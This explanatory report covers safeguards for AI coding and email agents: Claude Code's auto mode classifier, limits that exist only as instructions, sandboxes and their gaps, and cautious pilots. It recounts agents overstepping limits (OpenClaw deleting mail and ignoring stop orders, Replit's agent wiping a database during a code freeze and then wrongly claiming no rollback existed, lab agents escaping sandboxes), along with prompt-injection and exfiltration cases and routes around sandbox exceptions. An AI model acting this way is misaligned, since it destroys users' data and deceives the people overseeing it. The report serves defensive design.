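The August change loosened the limit for users who had been reading every prompt, unless they switched back, but it added a check for those who had been approving everything without checking. The users who most needed a check may have been the least affected, because Anthropic left existing defaults in place. Anyone who had set bypass mode as the default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch.

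At the same time, on 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the small cost of the extra computing the classifier uses on each action it checks. These users therefore no longer save money by turning the check off.

Anthropic has moved more slowly with Enterprise accounts. In August, it said that auto mode would remain optional for them to give administrators time to review the change, and that it planned to make auto mode their default in the coming month. In October, it said that administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations, so the change had evidently not happened yet. As of 28 November, its announcement listed no further change. Administrators can already make auto mode the default for everyone in the company, or switch it off.

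The October extension goes beyond what the evidence covers. Anthropic says its data are specifically about Claude Code, and the 1,053 testers judged commands in a coding environment. Users can review and reverse most edits in a coding project, but other Claude apps may handle a person's email, calendar or documents, where a mistake can reach other people before the user sees it. The classifier may work well in those apps too, but Anthropic's published results don't show it.

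### More output, and work that people still check

Anthropic also makes a commercial argument for auto mode. It says that among Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted it, people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests, but it doesn't describe how it made the comparison. Early adopters are often a product's heaviest users, so they may already have been producing more pull requests. The study of a company that doubled its pull requests also suggested that they can increase faster than people can review them. Because auto mode removes a check while the agent is working, it leaves more for reviewers to catch at the end.

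Even so, the 25% helps explain why companies want the change. A programmer who has to answer a prompt every few minutes can't leave an agent running overnight. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests in the morning. Before auto mode existed, he had begun building a similar system that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Nuro's engineers disliked the prompts, but the company thought it was too dangerous to skip them entirely.

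Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. This matches its warning in March and limits the claim that auto mode is safer than manual review to typical users approving typical commands. When an error could take down a service for thousands of people, an engineer has a reason to read slowly, and an 11% miss rate is much harder to accept.

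Some customers follow this advice. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, uses auto mode for most of his work. For changes to production infrastructure, he switches to a stricter setting and checks each action by hand. This should help him stay attentive for longer, because he checks only a small number of actions that he already knows are risky. But he has to switch modes himself, and if he forgets or doesn't realise that a task will affect production, the classifier makes the decision.

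Two customers let Claude run commands on their computers for hours without asking, but still require approval for its messages to other people. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for Zhou, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Their reasons go beyond preventing damage. Magnussen said he doesn't like Claude to "just act on my behalf" when he is communicating with another person. Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical.

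## Limits given only as instructions

Auto mode checks an action before the agent carries it out. Many people instead give an agent full access to a system and tell it in the chat to ask first, which is a weaker safeguard.

### An agent that was supposed to wait

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to email and other services. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using it to tidy her email. She works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* that the agent was already archiving old messages from some accounts when she gave it another inbox.

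Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the researcher's instruction to the agent: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." This suggest-only limit existed only in the instruction. The agent already had the access it needed to delete mail.

According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, the agent soon announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders it by instant message to stop. The agent carried on, and Yue wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". She stopped the agent by shutting down its processes there.

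TechBriefly (2026) puts the number of deleted emails at more than 200. The agent wrote afterwards that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Headlines about a wiped inbox probably overstate the loss, because archiving only moves a message out of the inbox and most mail services keep trashed messages for some weeks.

### How compaction can remove a rule

Yue blamed **context compaction**, the shortening of earlier text when a conversation outgrows what the model can hold. It typically works like this:

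1. At each step, the agent's software sends the model the conversation so far, including the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any emails it has read.
2. The text grows until it approaches the limit of the context window, the most text the model can take in at once.
3. The software replaces the older part with a shorter summary.
4. From then on, the model works from the summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it.

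Yue wrote that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. A summary could easily omit the order to wait, because it appeared only once while nearly every step of the work concerned which emails to remove. The agent had also been archiving mail in other accounts with her permission, so even a fairly good summary might have described its job as archiving mail.

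Her diagnosis is plausible but unproven. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had deleted instructions to "be proactive" beforehand and hadn't fully worked out the cause. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, because those messages were new. The agent may have received them only after finishing a batch of deletions. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw's software recognises a plain "stop". If so, differently worded orders may have reached the model as ordinary text.

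When Yue asked whether it remembered her rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This doesn't disprove her explanation that the rule was lost in compaction. Her question had just repeated the rule, so the model could have written the same reply either way.

The cause affects which remedy would work. The agent saved the rule in MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. That should help if the agent had lost the rule, but not much if it still had the rule and didn't follow it. Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions in either case.

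### Why the small inbox never showed the fault

Yue had tried the same procedure on a small "toy" inbox for weeks, and it had worked. She said that success had made her overconfident, and that it was a "rookie mistake" to trust the procedure with her real inbox.

Some invented numbers show why she learned so little from those weeks. Suppose the context window holds 150,000 words and the average email has 300. A test inbox of 50 emails contains only 15,000 words, so compaction never happens. An inbox of 5,000 emails contains 1.5 million words, enough for roughly ten compactions. If each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping the instruction, the chance that it survives all ten is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%.

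Running the test for longer wouldn't have helped. A long enough trial will probably reveal a mistake that happens at random in one run out of 500, but this fault needed a full context window, and the test inbox was too small to fill one. The test showed that the model understood the instruction, but Yue needed a test inbox about as large as the real one to find out whether the agent would keep to it. Company pilots that start with small, simple tasks can miss faults for the same reason.

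### A code freeze in capital letters

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where people describe the software they want and an agent writes it. Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr's account, he repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing the code. It then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

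Like Yue's instruction, the freeze existed only in the chat. SaaStr says Replit's software had no way to enforce a freeze. The app also used the same database for development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so an agent doing development work could destroy the live records.

The Stack notes that Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check how he worded the freeze. It also says the word "production" somewhat overstates the status of the database, which belonged to a quickly built test project.

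In a post dated 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work" (a rollback returns a project to an earlier saved state). The agent had claimed to him that it had destroyed every version of the database, and some reports also give the impression that the data was gone for good. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, for example, says the agent deleted the database "without warning or rollback".

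Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while *Fast Company*, as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, says Replit restored it.

The agent's false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believes recovery is impossible may not try it. The Stack reported that Replit's beginner's guide already described the rollback feature. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

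Journalists also repeated the agent's statement that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. The agent was wrong about whether its platform could restore a database, so its explanation of why it ran a command also deserves little trust.

### Which of Replit's remedies are enforced

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced several changes within days. Only one of them is clearly an enforced limit on the agent.

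| Remedy | What it does | Enforced limit on the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| separate development and production databases | keeps the agent's work away from live data | yes |
| better rollback and one-click restore | lets the user undo damage | no |
| access to Replit's documentation | lets the agent look up features such as rollback | no |
| planning-only mode | lets the user discuss changes before the agent makes any | unclear |

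Separate databases would have prevented this deletion even if the agent had ignored every warning. Replit's *Production Databases* says that the agent can't modify the production database, which holds the live data. But when the user publishes a new version of the app, publishing also applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database to the live one. If the agent deletes a column of phone numbers during development and the user publishes without noticing, the live database presumably loses its phone numbers too.

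Replit has in effect replaced an instruction with a draft-only limit on structural changes. The user can first try a change in a temporary copy of the live app, but still has to think to check whether the phone numbers are there.

Rollback reduces the damage from the other failures, though it doesn't stop the agent from doing anything. Replit can restore a live database to an earlier point. Anything customers entered after that point would normally be lost, so a restore an hour after the failure is much better than one a week after.

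Access to documentation might have prevented the agent's false answer about recovery. On 1 August, Replit gave the agent that access and made the two databases easier for users to tell apart (Replit, 2025). An agent that can read documentation may still give a wrong answer.

Replit introduced a **planning-only mode** in September, according to its *September 5, 2025* (2025). *Plan Mode* says users can plan without changes to their code or data, and that the agent starts work only after they select "Start building". *Plan vs. Build Mode* calls the mode "read-only". Neither explains whether the software removes the agent's editing tools or only tells the model not to use them. In the forum thread *New agent Build & Plan modes*, a user reports that the agent said the mode isn't fully guaranteed to prevent changes. This is weak evidence, given how wrong the agent was about rollback.

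A newer version of the page says that users can ask for a plan "without a separate mode". Replit advises them to say explicitly if they want a plan without implementation, which is close to what Lemkin did when he declared his freeze. If the newer page describes the whole product, the limit on the agent during planning is again only an instruction. The risk is smaller than it was in 2025, because the agent still can't modify the live database and users can roll back unwanted changes to the code.

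Lemkin had doubted from the start that a planning mode would be a true code freeze. A true freeze would need software that rejects every change, whichever mode the agent is in, until a person lifts the freeze.

### A reply on Meta's internal forum

The Information reported in March 2026 that an internal agent at Meta had posted on a company forum without approval, and Meta confirmed the incident. An engineer had asked the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent also posted its answer publicly, although the reply was meant only for the engineer.

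The advice was wrong, and an employee who followed it exposed company and user data to staff who were not authorized to see it. The exposure lasted almost two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta said nobody mishandled user data. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also reports that the company found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

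This case is less clear than Yue's or Lemkin's, because the reports don't mention an explicit instruction not to post. The engineer may have assumed that the agent would show its answer first. The agent could post to the forum, and no software made it wait for approval.

Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent took no technical action beyond giving an answer. The employee who followed the advice knew it came from a bot and could have checked it. This suggests that an enforced draft-only limit might not have prevented the exposure, because the engineer might not have noticed the mistake before posting the answer.

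### Two email agents

Suppose the manufacturer from the invoice example sets up two agents to answer suppliers. The first has full access to the mailbox but is instructed never to send anything. The second has credentials that only let it read mail and save drafts. A clerk reviews and sends the drafts from both.

| Situation | Agent told not to send | Agent unable to send |
|---|---|---|
| an ordinary query | saves a draft | saves a draft |
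| compaction removes the instruction | may send the reply | can't send it |
| a supplier's email contains a hidden order to forward invoices | may forward them | may draft the email, but can't send it |
| the clerk approves a wrong draft | the error reaches the supplier | the error reaches the supplier |

The second agent can still do a lot of harm. Like any draft-only agent, it can put confidential information into a draft or, if it has a search tool, into a web query. If it can create calendar invitations, it may be able to use them to send text to outsiders. If its credentials allow it to delete mail, it could repeat what happened to Yue, which had nothing to do with sending. A company therefore has to decide which actions it wants to prevent and check the agent's access for each one.

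On ordinary days, the difference between the two agents may be tiny. Suppose each handles 5,000 replies a year, 2% of the drafts are wrong, and the clerk catches 60% of the wrong ones. With either agent, about 40 bad replies a year reach suppliers. If the first agent disregards its instruction once in 1,000 replies, it sends five more without review, and probably none of those is wrong. By this measure, the company would gain far more from a clerk who caught more errors than from better access controls.

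But this calculation treats each failure as a separate accident. Once an agent loses its instruction, it lacks it for every email that follows, and it works much faster than the clerk. Yue's agent went from no unapproved deletions to hundreds in a single session. An attacker can also send the same hidden order to many companies and wait for one agent to follow it. These two dangers are the main reason to remove the agent's ability to send, and an average failure rate from quiet months is a poor guide to either.

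### Why people still rely on instructions

Telling an agent "don't send anything" takes a few seconds and needs no help from the IT department. To enforce the same rule, someone has to create a separate account for the agent, choose its permissions and check that it can still do its work. That may seem excessive for an experiment on a small inbox. Relying on the instruction becomes a problem when the experiment goes well and the user connects the real inbox without changing the setup.

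Existing software may also lack a permission to draft without sending. Companies usually let a clerk who writes letters send them too, so people who design mail systems for human users have little reason to separate the two. If one permission covers both, the company needs a small program between the agent and the mailbox. The program holds the full credentials but gives the agent only a "save draft" function. This is not difficult for a programmer, but it is more work than most people will do to tidy an inbox. Lemkin had even less choice, since by his account Replit's software couldn't enforce a freeze at all.

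An agent may also need a permission for one task that it shouldn't use for another. Yue wanted her agent to archive mail in some accounts but only make suggestions in the new one. Separate credentials for each account, with read-only access to the new inbox, would have allowed this. Lemkin's agent needed to change a database to build the app, but not the database with the live records. Where software can't separate permissions this way, the user has to either withhold access the agent needs or rely on an instruction.

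A company can find out which kind of limit it has by telling the agent, in a spare account, to email a colleague. If the email arrives, the limit was only an instruction. If it doesn't, the model may just have declined to send it this time, so someone still has to check the permissions.

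## Sandboxes for coding agents and for laboratory tests

A company can stop an agent from sending email by withholding that permission. A coding agent is harder to restrict this way because it writes new commands for every task, and nobody can list them all in advance. A sandbox instead limits what any command can access.

A sandbox helps where a permission prompt, like the one for setup.py, doesn't show what a program will do. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits while the program runs, so they hold even if a command does more than its name suggests, as Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code.

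### The parts of a sandbox

A company can combine five restrictions:

- **Files.** The agent's commands can change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder. Some files inside the project stay locked too, such as the agent's own settings, because an agent that could edit them could give itself more access.
- **Network destinations.** Commands reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each address against a list of permitted ones.
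- **Credentials.** Passwords and access keys stay outside the sandbox. When a command needs a key, the proxy can add it to the outgoing request, so the agent never holds it.
- **Disposable machines.** The agent works in a container (a program packaged with its own files and isolated from the rest of the computer) or in a virtual machine, a whole computer simulated in software. The company deletes it after the task.
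- **Test data.** Invented customers and orders take the place of real ones, much as Replit now keeps an app's development database apart from the live one.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), an agent without network limits could send out secret keys it found on the computer, and an agent without file limits could change the system to give itself network access. Separate machines can also keep data apart. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to use different environments for users or jobs that must not share data.

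OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox for Codex that is on by default, blocks network access, and limits changes to the project and temporary folders. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and it covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead, and local extensions run with the user's full access. To isolate all of these together, a company has to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a similar wrapper. Anthropic advises against relying on the shell sandbox alone when nobody is watching the agent.

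Claude Code's sandbox also restricts changing files more than reading them. By default, a command inside it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. Anthropic supplies no default list of credentials to protect, so each company has to write its own.

### Fixing a bug inside the sandbox

Suppose an online shop charges tax twice on some orders, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug and run the tests. Most of the work fits inside a sandbox, but some of it doesn't:

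| Step | What the sandbox does | Exception the step may need |
|---|---|---|
| correct the tax calculation | permits changes in the project folder | none |
| install a missing package | blocks the site that supplies it | permission for that site |
| run the quick tests | runs them without asking | sometimes a different test command |
| run tests that use a database | blocks the connection | running the command outside the sandbox |
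| send the fix for review | keeps the developer's credentials from the agent | a proxy that adds them, or a person who sends the fix |

Codex's cloud version installs what the project needs in a setup phase before the agent starts. This phase has network access and can use the company's secrets. OpenAI's software then removes the secrets, and by default the agent works offline. This works well as long as the developer knows in advance what the project needs. If the agent needs another package partway through, someone has to change the setup or give the agent network access.

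On the developer's own computer, Codex asks before it runs a command that needs the network. Claude Code asks the first time a command needs a new address, and the user can allow that address for the session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude Code lists the addresses a command needs and the classifier reviews them. The classifier's approval covers only that command.

The database tests are the hardest to run in Claude Code's sandbox. Most database programs don't use its proxy, so they can't connect even to an allowed address. Docker, which developers often use to run a test database, doesn't work inside the sandbox. The developer can exempt these commands from the sandbox, but they then run with the developer's full access to files and the network.

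One exception of this kind can remove much of the sandbox's protection. Docker can take its instructions from a file in the project folder, which the agent is allowed to edit, so the agent could write new instructions and have Docker run them outside the sandbox. Claude Code normally asks the user or the classifier before it runs an exempted command, but the request may show only the command and not the file behind it, which is the same weakness as with setup.py. Anthropic therefore recommends keeping exceptions narrow and first trying a smaller change, such as allowing one more folder or address, which keeps the command inside the sandbox.

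Claude Code may also retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but an existing rule that allows the command also allows the retry. Many users have such rules, and few can have expected them to let commands run outside a sandbox. An administrator can turn these retries off.

To send the fix for review, the agent has to push it to the platform that stores the company's code. In the web version of Claude Code, the real credentials stay outside the sandbox, and a proxy adds them only after checking that the agent is pushing to the branch it was given. When Codex runs on the developer's computer, it locks the folder that holds the project's history, so the agent presumably has to ask before it can even save a commit.

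### A sandbox that never started

Claude Code's sandbox needs certain programs on Linux and doesn't run directly on Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. A company may therefore believe that all its developers use a sandbox when some don't.

An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start in this situation, but then it won't start on an ordinary Windows computer either, so the company has to move developers who use Windows into a Linux environment or a container. Administrators also have to lock the lists of permitted folders and addresses, because otherwise developers can add to them.

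The simplest way to check a sandbox is to ask the agent to create a file in a folder outside the project that the sandbox should block. If the file appears, the sandbox isn't working. The developer has to ask the agent to do this, because a command that the developer types directly into Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox and so doesn't test it.

### What the 84% figure measures

When Anthropic announced the sandbox in October 2025, it said that the sandbox "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in internal usage. Anthropic didn't report in the announcement how many users this covered, over what period, how it measured the reduction or which prompts it counted. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* repeated the figure in May 2026 without a new measurement.

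A large reduction is plausible, since most commands in a coding task concern the project itself. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day, an 84% cut leaves 16. Hossain and colleagues found that people took about 16 seconds to decide on a conventional prompt. At that speed, the developer would save about 22 minutes a day, which would make up for half a day of sandbox setup in roughly two weeks. Many users approve prompts faster, so the real saving may be smaller.

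Fewer prompts don't by themselves make an agent safer. Bypass mode, for example, removes nearly all of them. Whether Anthropic is right to say "safely" depends on what the agent can do inside the sandbox without asking, and the 84% figure doesn't measure that.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted a user, but a second model reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

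The 92.8% that stayed inside the sandbox is a share of all actions, many of which, such as reading a file, might not have needed approval even without a sandbox, so it is not an update of Anthropic's 84%. OpenAI calls the example illustrative and notes that the proportions depend on the task and the setup. Still, the example suggests that a sandbox leaves few enough requests for a person to review each one carefully, if the company chooses human review.

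OpenAI chose a model to review the actions agents try to take outside the sandbox. In synthetic tests of agents that went too far, it stopped 90.3% of the bad actions. It doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, so an agent could delete the code that calculates a shop's taxes there, and the developer would have to restore it from an earlier version.

The users at OpenAI loosened their limits too, much as in the Claude Code figures. A "sizable minority" had allowed every command that begins with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One user had written a permanent rule that let Codex start a second copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals.

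### What a permitted address allows

In a February 2026 security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

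The instruction came from the user, so there was little reason for the model, or a classifier that checks for the user's consent, to block it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network addresses would have worked. Even a sandbox would have needed the right settings. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read credential files unless someone has listed them as blocked, and in its manual mode it would have prompted the user to approve the unfamiliar address. An employee already fooled by the email might well have approved it. A stricter setting blocks any address that isn't on the list of allowed addresses, without prompting the user.

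A list of permitted addresses can also fail to stop data theft even when it works as designed. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, has to contact Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

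Anthropic now checks whose account a request belongs to as well as where it is going. The company at first treated its list of permitted sites as a set of safe places, and now treats each entry as permission to use everything the site offers. Similarly, if the shop's developer permits a large code-sharing site so that the agent can download one package, the agent may also be able to upload customer records to it.

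### Asking at the edge of the project

Some systems let an agent make changes outside the project folder if the user approves them. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared computers. The agent can edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking. It must ask before changing anything else in the user's home folder, because some files there control the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off approval for routine commands.

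This is an approval policy, not a sandbox, because if the user says yes, the agent can do whatever that user could do. But the policy draws the line in a sensible place, because the user can review a bad edit within the project, whereas a submitted job runs under the user's name and takes up computers that other people share.

In one case, an agent worked on a program that reconstructs the first image of a black hole. After two runs failed, the agent found that three software packages were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the job. All 55 parts of the third run succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had typed only two chat messages.

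So approval at the edge of a project doesn't have to make an agent slow. The case doesn't show how often approval prevents harm, because Thareja and colleagues don't report how many requests users refused. They chose the cases themselves, and most users so far are the system's developers and collaborators who already know the underlying software. A company's staff may find it harder to judge the requests. The team has not let the agent submit jobs on its own, and plans to collect evidence on how often the agent's repairs succeed before considering it.

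### What isolation costs

A company has to keep updating its sandbox rules, because each new tool, folder or address needs a decision. OpenAI (2026) describes how it configures Codex for its own employees. It permits some addresses, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It lets engineers run certain harmless commands outside the sandbox, such as those that only display information about a running system. Although it develops Codex, OpenAI still studies its logs to see how often the network limits block or interrupt work, and adjusts the rules accordingly.

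A sandbox that is too tight brings back the frequent approval requests it was meant to reduce. When OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows, it worried that limiting file changes too much would make Codex ask for approval constantly. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who see too many routine requests to widen the sandbox in small ways first, instead of teaching the reviewing model to approve them all.

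Strong isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, and if the machine failed to start, users couldn't use the product. The company then moved the part that handles the conversation outside, so that Claude could still help find the fault. The code that Claude runs stayed in the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved some extensions out, because they had to work with databases and other programs on the user's computer.

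The virtual machine that contained the agent also hid it from companies' security teams, because the security software on employees' computers couldn't monitor activity inside it. Administrators can collect records of what the agent did, but only afterwards.

Some tasks require real data, which an isolated agent can't reach. The shop's agent can use invented orders to correct a tax calculation, but it needs the real ones to find out which customers paid too much last month. An agent that answers suppliers about invoices needs the delivery records and the accounts to give a substantive reply. A sandbox also doesn't change what the agent sends to the model. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the prompts and the files that the agent reads, including any confidential data in them.

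### Does isolation keep projects in the trial stage?

Some executives go further and argue that isolation stops agents from ever becoming useful. TechRadar's *From Black Box to White Box*, an opinion piece by the chief information officer of the software services company Globant, claims without examples or data that overly isolated agents "rarely progress beyond expensive prototypes". It also claims, without a source, that nearly 95% of AI pilots stall before reaching production, and blames this on companies losing confidence in how the systems behave. That loss of confidence is a different explanation from isolation, and might even be a reason companies isolate agents.

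PYMNTS's *AI Agents Force Finance to Fix the Sandbox Problem* reports research from *MIT Sloan Management Review* on finance departments whose AI projects never leave their "sandboxes". The word there means the trial stage, so the article isn't evidence about technical sandboxes. The researchers blame the way finance teams organise their work. Employees treat the AI's output as one more thing to review, and nobody looks at it under the pressure of a quarter's end. More access to company systems wouldn't solve this, because employees would still lack the time to review the output.

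Coding agents are a clear counterexample. OpenAI requires its employees to run Codex in a sandbox, and more than half of the company's use of the Codex desktop app, measured by text processed, is in the mode that combines the sandbox with a reviewing model. OpenAI makes the product, so it has more skill and motivation than most companies. Coding also suits isolation unusually well, because a project folder contains most of what a programmer needs.

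The claim is more plausible for an agent whose job is to connect several company systems. But a company may keep such an agent isolated because the agent makes too many mistakes, in which case the isolation results from the project's problems rather than causing them. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing similar projects that differ mainly in how much access the agent had, and neither article does this.

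The Globant executive recommends widening an agent's access step by step as it proves reliable. This is reasonable, and the exceptions in a coding sandbox work in much the same way. But a good record with narrow access, like a pilot on low-risk tasks, is limited evidence of how the agent will behave when it could do more harm.

### When laboratory sandboxes failed

AI laboratories also use sandboxes for riskier work, such as testing how well a model can break into computer systems. In 2026, agents that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing or training reached real outside systems, in Anthropic's case during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

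Both companies stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this type on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

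On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI lifted that hold, an agent in a training run again reached an outside service. OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead links the pause to incidents over the summer, and adds that OpenAI will resume training only when it is confident it has additional safeguards. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a restart by early October.

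The second pause was much broader than the first. This suggests that OpenAI no longer thought it could fix each gap and carry on, although it may also have been responding to public and political pressure.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A better sandbox can't fully solve that problem, because customers would have run the model in thousands of environments that OpenAI doesn't control, many of them with the gaps described above.

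Outside monitoring may increase too. In September, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These are only promises so far, but such evaluators could find a misconfigured test that a company's own staff had missed.

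### What an ordinary company should check

These incidents are weak evidence of how often a released model will leave a company's sandbox while fixing a tax bug. The laboratories used some of their most capable models, including unreleased ones, and a hacking test gives an agent the goal of getting into systems, a goal the shop's agent doesn't have.

Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to complete a task. The company expects more capable models to make fewer mistakes but to be better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A blocked database connection, for example, could lead an agent to look for a way around it.

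The problem of configuration carries over most directly to ordinary companies. Anthropic reports that its virtual machines and other widely used isolation software have proved dependable. The part that failed in Cowork was a proxy the company had built itself. An ordinary company should therefore be most suspicious of the rules and exceptions it has added to a standard product.

The company has an easier job than a laboratory in some respects, because it can turn off the network completely while the tests run, keep live credentials off the machine and use invented orders without preventing the agent from fixing the tax calculation. Before relying on the sandbox, it can have the agent try to change a file outside the project, read a fake password file and contact an address that isn't on the list. All three attempts should fail. The company needs to repeat these checks whenever someone adds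 an exception, such as exempting Docker, because the sandbox is then no longer the one it tested.

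## Pilots at a bank and in Utah's prescription renewals

The American bank Axos began with a wide pilot and then cut it back. Utah approved a pilot for prescription renewals in which physicians check every decision at first and would later check only a small sample.

### Three hundred testers without a goal

Kevin Hearn, who heads consumer bank development at Axos, gave 300 employees an AI agent without telling them what to achieve with it and got 300 different results, according to *Enterprises Contain AI Agents to Balance Risk, Reward* (Shittu, 2026). Some employees used the agent to write code and some to fix it, while others struggled to prompt it, and the quality of the code varied. Hearn later considered this a mistake and cut the group to between five and seven people. They now develop an agent for one area with the employees who will use it, and only then pass it on. Axos started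 with internal agents, such as those for business analysis and engineering, and Hearn says the technology has no access to the outside world.

The bank could hardly have used the first trial to decide whether to continue. If 40 of the 300 employees had produced bad code, Hearn couldn't have known whether the cause was the agent, the prompts or the choice of task. A small team working on one task can compare results and correct the prompts.

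But a pilot with a small team can't show how other employees will cope. The large trial revealed that ordinary employees struggle to prompt the agent, a problem that a few people who refine agents all day might never notice. Hearn gave no figures for errors or savings before or after the cut, so the case is better evidence for having a goal than for any particular team size.

T-Mobile, the phone company, lets AI deal with customers through its T-Life app. Its director of AI engineering told Shittu that the company monitors everything and tries not to release things if it doesn't know whether they will work. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, runs its agents in a contained environment and passes its language models through a system meant to prevent invented answers. Neither company gave error rates. With monitoring, unlike keeping agents internal, a company may learn of a wrong answer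 only after a customer has received it.

### What Utah allowed

Utah's prescription renewal program is a pilot rather than a sandbox in the technical sense, because nothing isolates the software from the world and the prescriptions go to real pharmacies for real patients. The state calls the program a regulatory sandbox, meaning that it agrees not to enforce certain rules against one company for a limited time.

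In January 2026, the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a startup whose AI renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient opens an account and proves her identity through an outside service.
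2. She photographs the label or the pill bottle, and the software checks that the name matches.
3. The system looks in Surescripts, a national record of dispensed medicines, for a more recent prescription.
4. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health.
5. It recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician.

The system may not start a new medicine or change a dose. In the first phase, a physician must also approve each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, so the system can only suggest renewals. Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. When a reporter tried the system for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), it refused to renew a normally eligible medicine and transferred the reporter to a doctor by video.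 The reporter had recently refilled the prescription, so the refusal may have been correct.

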